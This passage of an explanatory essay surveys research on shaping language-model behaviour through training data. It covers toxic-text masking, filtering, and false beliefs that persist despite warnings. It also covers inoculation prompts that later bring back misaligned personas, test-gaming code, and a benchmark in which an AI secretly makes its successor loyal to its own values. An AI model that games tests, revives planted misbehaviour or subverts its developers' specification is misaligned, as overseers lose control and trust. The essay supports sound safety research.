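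The toxic baseline generated significantly more toxic text than any other model. The control generated the least, but toxic comments were hardest to identify from its internal state. Training on harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the gain came from reading abuse rather than from familiarity with Reddit. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline while generating much less of it, so in this experiment a model did not need practice at producing abuse to learn to recognise it.

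Wang and colleagues then trained the models on 150,000 example instructions and answers, a small version of the first stage of post-training. Every model's recognition score rose, and any other model that beat the SLUNG models on one of the two measures still did worse on the other.

The penalty in the unlikelihood version also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless text. Wang and colleagues measured each model's perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) on harmless Reddit text. The masked model scored 17.1, the toxic baseline 17.4 and the unlikelihood model 17.9. The penalty seems to have made the model less likely to predict the ordinary conversation around the abuse, as well as the abuse itself.

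### Facts about people the model does not name

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the method to names. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on made-up facts about invented authors and labelled the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model questions about these authors and had another language model mark the answers.

| Training | Gave an author's name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
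|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Without this training, the model often copied names from the questions. When asked what the invented Roshni Rahman was best known for, the masked model answered that "she" was best known for writing chick lit. It had connected the name to the genre even though training never rewarded it for producing the name. Training didn't penalize it for using names either, so removing the reward for producing a word can, it seems, be enough to make the word rare.

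The separation caused both SLUNG models to give fewer correct answers than the model with ordinary training. The experiment also separated a name from the facts attached to it, which is easier than separating knowledge of a dangerous procedure from the ability to describe it. Hiding the name would not help if the facts were dangerous.

### Watching without rehearsing

Masking resembles watching a behaviour without rehearsing it. Bandura found that people can learn a behaviour by watching alone, though they remember it better if they practise it or imagine practising it. Ordinary pretraining resembles compulsory rehearsal, because the model has to predict every word of every insult and training corrects each prediction. With masking, the model still processes the insult but is trained to predict only what comes after it.

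The children who had only watched could still reproduce the whole attack when offered stickers, and we don't know whether the masked model could do something similar. Wang and colleagues hoped to prevent models from "ever learning to generate undesired behaviors", but they measured what the models wrote in response to a fixed set of prompts, which is like leaving the child alone with the doll. To repeat the second half of Bandura's experiment, they would have needed to try to elicit the abuse with jailbreaks or further training, and they leave jailbreaks to future work.

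The text generation method widens this gap, because the software always chose the model's most probable next token. If training raised the probability of an insult from 1% to 20% while a civil word stayed at 30%, the software would still choose the civil word, and the toxicity score would not change.

Masking did not entirely prevent toxic output either. In a smaller test with 1 billion training tokens and one run per condition, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text made the masked model better at recognising toxicity but also made its output somewhat more toxic, though the increase was much smaller than with ordinary training. This may be because the classifier missed some abuse, which the model then learned in the ordinary way, or because predicting how people talk in hostile threads teaches a model something about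 hostility even when the worst sentences are masked.

The experiment measured understanding with a linear probe, which can show that information about toxicity is present in the model's internal state, but not that the model would use it when answering a user. The experiment also changed only the final stretch of training for one small model, so the result may not hold for a large model trained on abusive text in this way from the start.

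### Removing the knowledge

Deleting harmful text from the training data prevents a model from learning about a behaviour as well as from practising it. This suits cases where developers worry more about what a model can do, such as help somebody make a weapon, than about how it tends to behave.

Rathi and Radford tested deletion on medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to produce models that knew no medicine but remained good at related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and used a classifier to find medical tokens. One method masked the loss on those tokens, as SLUNG does. Another also replaced them with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. A third deleted whole documents.

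They worked with single tokens because models can pick up abilities from fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Deleting every document that contains such a fragment would also remove a lot of harmless text.

The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The largest model trained with whole documents deleted did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in other subjects. When asked ordinary health questions, the models with token filtering still used medical words but seldom correctly, as in an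 answer that began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also ran an experiment similar to Bandura's reward test. They trained the models further on medical text, as an adversary might, and measured how much each needed to match an unfiltered model. One comparison model had learned medicine normally before an "unlearning" method scrambled its representation of the subject. At the largest size, the masked model needed about 3 times as much text as this unlearned model, and the model that had never seen the medical tokens needed about 13 times as much.

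The masked model therefore needed less than a quarter as much retraining as the one with the blanks. We would expect this if it had learned some medicine just by reading about it, much as the children learned by watching. The result comes from medicine, so it can't show how quickly a masked model would learn to write abuse, but it is a reason to doubt that masking stops a model from learning anything from the masked text.

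In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues had already used document filtering to remove weapons-related knowledge from training data. Rathi and Radford report that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times as resistant to adversarial training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. But filtering did not protect against an attacker who retrieved the missing information and put it in the model's context, whereas post-training safeguards did. Because a model can repeat information from its context that it never learned in training, Rathi and Radford recommend using both kinds of protection.

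### Skills and dispositions

Filtering works on skills because many of them depend on specific information. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon cannot do so without knowing which chemicals to combine. A disposition, such as a tendency to insult people, needs very little such information. Bandura held that people who already have the components of a behaviour can easily combine them into a new pattern. The components of an insult are ordinary words, grammar and some idea of what hurts, all of which a model will learn from polite text.

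Rathi and Radford found evidence of this difference when they trained their filtered models to refuse health questions. The model with blanked-out tokens knew less medicine than the unfiltered model but refused these questions about twice as often, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The researchers suggest that it only had to notice words it had never learned to use. A model trained without toxic documents lacks this clue, because it has seen nearly all the same words in harmless sentences. Although the filtered models could recognise unfamiliar material, they struggled in a further test to tell neurology from infectious disease, both of which filtering had removed.

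Rathi and Radford nevertheless expect their results to extend to character traits and to stories about misbehaving AI. They did not test this, and their explanation of the refusals gives some reason to doubt it. Tice and colleagues made a base model choose harmful options less often by removing most discussion of AI from its training data, so deleting text can weaken at least some tendencies. However, their filter removed good examples along with bad ones, and their model still had all the general knowledge it needed to describe a treacherous AI.

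For a disposition, it may be more useful to separate recognising a behaviour from being inclined to produce it, as SLUNG attempts to do. A model that moderates a forum has to recognise threats without making them, and deleting every threat from its training text would make them harder to recognise. This separation offers much less protection when a skill consists of information. A model that understands a recipe well enough to correct someone else's mistakes has already learned most of what a dangerous user would want from it.

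## Punishment, warnings and other framing in the text

A story seems safer for a child if the villain gets caught. Bandura's 1965 experiment supports this, since children who saw the attacker spanked copied less of the attack. Much harmful text has similar framing. Novelists often have murderers caught, journalists report the punishment along with the crime, and editors put warnings above racist speeches. If this framing affected models as it affects children, developers could keep harmful text in the training data as long as it came with such framing.

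### A moral at the end of the story

Consider a very short story: "Ned was furious with his sister. He tipped her goldfish down the sink. Nobody would play with him for a month, because it is wicked to hurt an animal out of spite." Call the opening sentence b, the act a and the ending m. A model predicts text from left to right, so its loss on the whole story is

−ln q(b) − ln q(a | b) − ln q(m | b, a)

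The middle term, the loss on the act, does not depend on the ending. It would be the same if Ned's friends had cheered him instead. Likewise, a model training on written versions of Bandura's film would have the same loss on the attack whichever of the three endings followed.

The ending can still have an indirect effect, because a model uses the same parameters for the whole story. It will predict the punishment better if it represents what Ned did as cruel, so training on the ending may change how it represents cruelty, which may affect what it writes later. But the last term doesn't require cruelty to become less likely, since a model can predict the punishment perfectly and still assign a high probability to Ned hurting the fish. Masking had a similar result in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where training on more abuse with masking helped a model recognise it but also made its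 output somewhat more toxic.

The moral can also come first: "It is wicked to hurt an animal out of spite. Ned was furious with his sister. He tipped her goldfish down the sink." The loss on the act is then −ln q(a | m, b), so the moral affects it directly. The moral probably makes the act more likely, because authors who begin by condemning cruelty to animals often go on to describe it. For example, it might raise the probability from 5% to 60%.

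| Version | Probability of the act | Loss on the act (nats) | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment afterwards | 5% | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Praise afterwards | 5% | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Moral first | 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The last column is the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability, which determines how strongly training raises the probability of the act. The increase is smaller when the moral comes first because the model has already assigned a higher probability to something cruel. A moral at the start might therefore offer some protection, but only by making the cruelty more predictable.

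### Documents that deny their own claims

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on false statements, which are easier to measure than bad conduct. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document, saying the story was fabricated and nobody should believe it.

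They fine-tuned a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on these documents, using a separate copy for each claim. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on chosen text. They then asked 50 questions about each claim, including some designed to detect whether the model was only repeating the documents.

| Condition | Average belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
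| Fine-tuned on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Given the documents with warnings in context, without fine-tuning | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuned on documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |

The warnings reduced belief in the claims by less than four percentage points. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it had the same documents in context, but fine-tuning on those documents still led it to believe the claims. Adding reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 showed the same effect. When Mayne and colleagues labelled the documents as fiction, or gave the claims a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen model's average belief still rose from 12% to more than 97%.

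Corrections, such as naming Noah Lyles as the real winner of the 100 metres, worked better but left considerable belief in the claims, especially the more plausible ones. Belief almost disappeared when the sentence itself contained the denial, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Mayne and colleagues tested this on two claims and found belief rates of 0% and 7%.

The 7% came from documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist when asked open questions, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers masked the loss on words related to dentistry. The model seems to have linked the man with the job simply because training rewarded it for predicting the two together.

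Mayne and colleagues then tested conduct by training models on generated conversations in which an assistant behaved badly. Each document began with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters trained on these documents misbehaved about as much as one trained on bad conversations without the warning. The effect was strongest on questions similar to those in the training conversations, and some other models did not show it. The evidence is therefore weaker for conduct than for facts, but it suggests that developers cannot rely on a warning to make harmful text safe.

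These warnings came before the harmful text, so word order cannot be the whole explanation. In the goldfish story, the moral helped only because it made the act more predictable. A notice that the document below is false doesn't identify the false claim, so Ed Sheeran's name is still a surprise. A warning that repeats the claim makes it easier to predict later in the document, but the model is also trained to predict the warning, where the claim is still a surprise.

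A short test that Mayne and colleagues ran outside the paper fits this account. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, masked the loss on that paragraph, and trained the model to answer with the whole document. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. Since the claim was already in the context, the model could predict it in the document without changing what it believed.

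### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two teams working separately in 2025 found that a model is less likely to learn an unwanted behavior from its training examples if the prompts in those examples request that behavior. Developers leave the request out when people use the model. Both teams called the method inoculation prompting.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction to use capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

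Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on abusive replies. They trained a base model on persuasive and toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. During training, the prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five requests made the model less abusive than a comparison model that was trained without a request and given a safety instruction only during testing. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not work. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response".

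Wichers and colleagues also trained a model entirely on programs that passed the one test shown to it but failed on other inputs. With two of the four requests for cheating that they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, even though training only on cheating would be expected to make it cheat.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction requesting a behaviour works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. Training on a Spanish answer then produces an upward push of 0.99 without the instruction but only 0.05 with it. This smaller push does little to change the model's general habits.

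In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that a request had to describe the behaviour. When they trained on computer code with security flaws, an instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors gave good protection, while a very similar one that did not mention errors gave none. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that another called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked as a request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well as a request for capitals.

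Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well it protected the model. The correlations in four tests ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth test, none of the requests to cheat made the base model cheat before training, yet they still protected it. Either the requests made cheating more likely, but not by enough to show up in the model's answers, or something besides surprise matters.

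Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain inoculation in *The Persona Selection Model* by proposing that training on an answer makes the Assistant, the character who replies to users, more like the sort of person who would give that answer. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions. This would explain why including a request in the training prompt limits emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

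The forum example connects the explanations based on surprise and character. An unprovoked insult raised the probability that its author was abusive from 5% to 81%. If somebody asks to be insulted for a joke, and both kinds of author agree 90% of the time, an insult gives no information about its author, and the probability of an abusive author stays at 5%. But if someone insults people just after being warned not to, the warning would probably make us think worse of them.

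### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model still learns the behaviour, and a suitable prompt can bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mix of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the format of those 90 questions, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

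The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of ten models now gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers restored it. The instruction had become a cue that worked even when its meaning was reversed. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates, although the results varied widely between training runs.

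Inoculation midtraining, a related method, has a similar problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad behaviour to a "quarantine" context marked by an invented word. Misalignment on questions similar to the training examples was 0.21 without a cue and 0.51 with the quarantine cue. Negating the prompt or replacing the invented word with an English synonym often still brought out the behaviour.

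*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts were more likely to revive a behaviour when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The study covered only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, and it was correlational, so the internal similarity may not be the cause.

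Giving the bad behaviour a respectable purpose has a similar effect. Earlier research found that a model trained on insecure code did not become broadly harmful if the users in the training examples asked for the code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with ordinary test questions, but when they added a note to the questions saying that the answer was for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

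Inoculation may work better when the training examples are close to what the model would write anyway. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. Given the exact same instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any visible effect on the model trained on its own answers.

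Wichers and colleagues found other drawbacks to inoculation. Two of their six models became more willing to behave badly when asked, and early results suggested that the protection might weaken with longer training. In Bandura's terms, inoculation reduces the performance of bad behavior much more than its acquisition.

### Labels for good and bad text

A developer can also label every sentence in the training text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used an automatic classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then placed a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before it. When the trained model generated text following the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

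The political replies show why this can work. Perfectly accurate markers would change the ideal predictor's probability of an insult from 10% everywhere to 0% after the good marker and 100% after the bad one. The model still learns to write insults, but it learns to write them after the bad marker. In effect, Korbak and colleagues' markers are like the punishment at the end of Ned's story, except that they come before the act and so can affect the loss on it.

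The good sentences matter as much as the bad ones here, because training on them penalises the model for predicting insults after the good marker. In the main Negation Neglect experiment, every document about a claim carried warnings, so no contrasting examples trained the model to predict the claim only after a warning. Inoculation prompting works without such contrasts in the fine-tuning data, but it relies on a model that can already follow requests.

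Korbak and colleagues trained a small model with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text, so the exact figures may not hold for today's much larger models. They also found that using markers throughout pretraining reduced toxicity much more than adding them only in a later stage of training.

Maini and colleagues later used a single tag for potentially unsafe content. They scattered it through harmful passages, at 5% of positions, and never put it in safe ones. While generating text, the software could check how likely the tag was to follow each candidate continuation and discard the half it was most likely to follow. This method uses the model's knowledge of harmful text to avoid producing more of it.

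After ordinary training on maths, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded against the model that had seen tags during pretraining, compared with about 30% against a model that had standard pretraining and saw tags only during fine-tuning. This agrees with the result from Korbak and colleagues, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of early tags because the first model's pretraining also included rewritten harmful text and lessons about it.

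### Changing the words themselves

Maini and colleagues required every sentence of their rewritten web pages to be safe when read alone. Similarly, the only form of denial that worked well in the Negation Neglect experiments put "did not" in the same sentence as the claim. Rewriting replaces the harmful sentences, which a warning at the top of the page would leave intact for the model to learn.

They also added two kinds of text made from the worst material. One consisted of conversations in which somebody makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. The other, called moral education, consisted of articles based on these conversations that explained why the conduct was wrong. The table extends their earlier comparison, using the same test.

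| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest improvement, but their own figures show a bigger drop from adding refusals (8.5 percentage points) than from adding moral education (5.1). They added moral education after the refusals, so we don't know what it would have achieved without them. Both seem to have helped. This may be because training on a refusal makes the words of the good behaviour more likely, whereas training on Ned's story makes the bad behaviour followed by its punishment more likely.

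A better story for a model might therefore be one where Ned is furious with his sister but leaves her goldfish alone. Ned would then be more like the quiet adult in the first Bobo doll experiment than the attacker who was spanked in the later one.

### Why training loses the warning

Mayne and colleagues attribute Negation Neglect to an inductive bias, a tendency for training to settle on one solution when several fit the data. To test this, they trained a model on documents that described a made-up 2015 eruption of Mount Vesuvius and contained repeated warnings. At the same time, they trained it on 150 questions with answers that did not endorse the claim. The model learned to predict the documents while denying that the eruption had happened.

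The model trained with the extra answers had a loss of 1.12 on new documents with warnings, the same as a model trained without those answers. Believing the warnings therefore did not make the documents harder to predict. But when the researchers removed the extra answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. Mayne and colleagues do not know why further training moved the model away from a solution consistent with the warnings.

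Language models can have trouble with negation in general. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question was negated, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models whose internal representation of truth seemed to track whether a city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Post-training corrected their answers.

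However, misreading the warnings cannot explain most of Negation Neglect, because the same model mostly rejected the claims when the warnings were in its context. The model also learned negations well from fine-tuning when "did not" was in the same sentence as the claim.

If the problem lies in how training changes the parameters, changing that process may help more than writing better warnings. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) describes a module that edits fine-tuning updates so that the model treats a document as false. The module largely overcame Negation Neglect, and the effect lasted when further training pushed the model back towards the document's claim.

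### Fiction and the illusory truth effect

Models correctly identify Harry Potter as fiction, although their training text contains many descriptions of Hogwarts. If training always lost the distinction between a claim and its framing, they should describe the school as real. This is a serious objection to applying Negation Neglect to pretraining, where most harmful text enters a model.

These experiments fine-tune a model on many documents about one false claim, which pushes it repeatedly in the same direction, while pretraining mixes the claim with other text that contradicts it. A model that predicted Ed Sheeran's name whenever a text mentioned the 2024 Olympic 100 metres would predict ordinary sports reports badly. Mayne and colleagues also point out that many documents explicitly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model does not have to learn this from the novels.

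The team recalls a test, not included in the paper, in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more outlandish claims, belief ended close to zero. In another informal test, a team member trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023. The documents contained no warnings, but the model often dismissed the event as fiction, sometimes linking it to the disaster film *San Andreas*. A model may recognise a story as fiction more easily when it resembles fiction in its earlier training data.

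The forum user gabeorosan initially reported in *gabeorosan's shortform* that attributing a false document to a known fiction author worked better than just calling it false. After another user objected that a single claim wasn't enough to test this, gabeorosan agreed that differences in phrasing explained much of the result. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that familiar kinds of framing work better.

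Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example of Negation Neglect. Publishers usually leave them online with a retraction notice. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. They did not pursue this because the training data may also have contained the original version without the notice and other articles about the paper.

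The fine-tuning method could also matter. Mayne and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the model's existing ones. Varying the size of this set made little difference, but they have not shown that training all the parameters on a large mixture of data gives the same result. The results suggest that condemnation can't be assumed to work in pretraining, especially when it appears in a separate sentence and little other text supports it.

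People make a related mistake called the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement makes them more inclined to believe it, even if it is false. Someone who has read several times that Ed Sheeran did not win an Olympic medal might later vaguely think he was an athlete. But warnings usually weaken the effect in people, and Mayne and colleagues think warnings like theirs would cancel it, although they are unsure about the long term. A careful reader would finish one of their documents knowing the story was false, while the fine-tuned models usually answered as if it were true.

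## Whom people imitate and which text shapes an AI assistant

People can ask who is making a claim they doubt. They also choose much of what they watch and copy some demonstrators far more readily than others. A model does not choose its pretraining text, so its developers' selection matters a great deal. Some of that text describes how AI systems behave, and several experiments suggest that these descriptions affect how an AI assistant behaves.

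### How people choose whom to copy

A toddler with a new toy may experiment with it, watch another child or follow an adult's instructions, and can switch between these without anyone arranging it. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) see this flexibility as a major difference between children and current AI. Older children and adults also choose many of their own films and games, so people who watch a lot of violence may already have liked it.

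Even within a single task, people are selective about when they watch others. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had participants play a game in which they needed an amulet, held by only one of several wizards, to reach a treasure chest. At each step, players could move or watch another character who usually knew which wizard to visit. They hardly watched when the wizards were close enough for players to check themselves, and they watched longer when the other character's first moves left its destination unclear. The researchers predicted these choices with a formula that weighed the downside of watching against what the character's likely goal would reveal, and the correlations were at least 0.90 in every experiment. In an earlier version of the game, described in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*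 (2025), players watched one character for an average of 2.9 steps, but for 7.0 steps after the researchers added two more wizards.

People also use simpler rules to choose whom to copy. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* describes a success bias (copying people who do well) and a prestige bias (copying people whom others respect or imitate). Prestige is useful when skill is hard to see directly. Chimpanzees may have a similar preference. *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees* (Horner, Proctor and colleagues, 2010) reports that when two chimpanzees obtained food in different ways, observers preferred the method of the older, higher-ranking one. That animal also had a better record of success, so the observers may have cared about its skill more than its rank.

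Children take account of a demonstrator's age, familiarity and trustworthiness, according to *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*. Group membership can matter more than good behaviour. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) describes a study in which researchers divided children aged four to eight into groups. The children tended to copy their own group's way of doing a task, even after seeing members of that group behave badly. Psychologists use the term "identification" for this sort of effect.

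### Doubting the source

People can understand a statement without believing it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the mental processes that protect people from misinformation. They argue that a reliable source must be both competent and benevolent, since an expert may lie and a kind person may be mistaken.

These processes start early. At 16 months, children notice when somebody uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds prefer information from a kind person over a malevolent one. Children didn't understand that a statement from someone described as a liar was false until they were about four.

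Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if the mind accepts every statement first and checks it later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. The reply is convincing for statements people care about, but people also read many things they don't care about.

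Vigilance also often relies on poor evidence. People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, and after seeing a face for only a tenth of a second, they judge whether it looks trustworthy.

### Copying without much thought

People sometimes copy actions that serve no purpose. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues placed a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor slid away some bolts and poked a stick into a hole in the top, neither of which helped, then used the stick to pull a reward from the front. Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the reward out, 84 copied at least some of the useless steps. Only 18 of 121 visitors who had seen no demonstration performed any of them.

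Psychologists call this copying of useless actions over-imitation. The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't copying to please the researchers. Adults copied as much as children did. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans (Homo Sapiens) Best Explained as the Result of an Evolved Conformist Bias?* cites earlier studies in which adults copied useless actions more faithfully than preschool children did.

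Schleihauf and Hoehl tested whether a demonstrator's character affects how much children copy. Five-year-olds drew with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Either the wrongdoer or the helper then showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, adding useless steps such as clapping and pushing a lever. The children copied the wrongdoer's useless steps as much as the helper's.

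Next, the other adult got a marble out directly. The children then copied fewer of the useless steps. Those who had learned the steps from the helper still performed more of them than children who had seen no demonstration, but those who had learned them from the wrongdoer did not. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children first copy almost automatically and consider who the demonstrator was only when they know of an alternative. The experiment did not test whether the children would also tear up pictures, so it is poor evidence that they copy cruelty as freely as useless steps.

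Copying other people can help even when it looks irrational. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of eight adults to work out whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. In each of 20 rounds, each person drew a ball that everyone in the group could see. In some groups, people could also see each other's guesses, which added no information about the urn. By the last round, someone who ignored the guesses and just counted the balls would have been right more than 99% of the time.

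Participants relied heavily on other people's guesses when the numbers of red and green draws were close, which improved their choices. They picked the colour with more draws 79% of the time, compared with 73% in groups that saw only the draws. The guesses helped because people were bad at counting. Agranov and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people had private information and several of them moved at once. Those participants would have done much better to ignore their predecessors.

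### What a model cannot choose

Dupoux and colleagues describe learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts, who collect and filter the data and decide the order of the training stages. A system that learns only from a fixed collection of text has no built-in way to choose what to read next. Reinforcement learning changes this a little, because the model learns from its own outputs, but developers still choose the tasks and the rewards.

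Pretraining also gives weight to repetition that a sensible reader would discount. Suppose 100 web pages give the year a bridge opened. Ninety copied 1931 from the same careless blog, and ten copied 1913 from the county archive. If nothing in the context indicates the source, the ideal predictor gives 1931 a probability of 90%.

A careful reader would count the 90 copies as one source. Suppose she thinks the blog gets such dates right 60% of the time and the archive 95%, and she knows that one of the two dates is correct. The relative weights are 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for the archive's date and 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 for the blog's date, 1931. Her probability for 1931 is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.41, or about 7%. Developers often delete duplicate pages before training, which reduces the problem, but reworded copies can remain.

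A model can still learn which source says what. If the context mentions the county archive, the ideal predictor switches to 1913. A model can also learn to rely more on some sources than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on definitions marked with one of two meaningless tags. Only definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers to questions elsewhere in the training data. When they then trained the models on new definitions, the models made more use of those with the first tag.

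That is a real counterpart to preferring an accurate informant, although the models could learn which tag was useful only from other training data. It also involves only competence, whereas a three-year-old can distrust someone for being unkind. Unkindness would affect the models only if it helped to predict the text.

A two-year-old who hears a statement she thinks is false may object to it. In pretraining, a statement to which the model assigned a low probability instead produces a larger adjustment than one to which it assigned a high probability. The model has no separate step for rejecting a statement because of its source. In this respect, pretraining resembles the first, automatic stage of copying in Schleihauf and Hoehl's experiment. Any preference for good demonstrators over bad ones has to come from patterns in the text or from later training.

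### Adding text about AI systems

If models learn how each kind of character behaves, they presumably learn how AI systems behave too, and many stories about AI systems are alarming. Tice and colleagues made a base model choose harmful options less often by removing most discussion of AI from its training data. They also tested the effect of adding such discussion, to see whether predictions that AI will misbehave could be self-fulfilling. When told to answer as an AI, a model would predict what an AI does, and that prediction would become its behaviour.

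They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. All four finished pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage that uses higher-quality text. The first model received ordinary text, and the second received text without most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by language models, that made up about 1% of their training data. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems made harmful choices in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they made good ones. Both sets included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI had not done the opposite.

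Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions, each a short scenario with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions were held out, with no documents written for them, to test whether any effect would spread.

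The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option. The last two columns give the results after identical post-training, with an added instruction in the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
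| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

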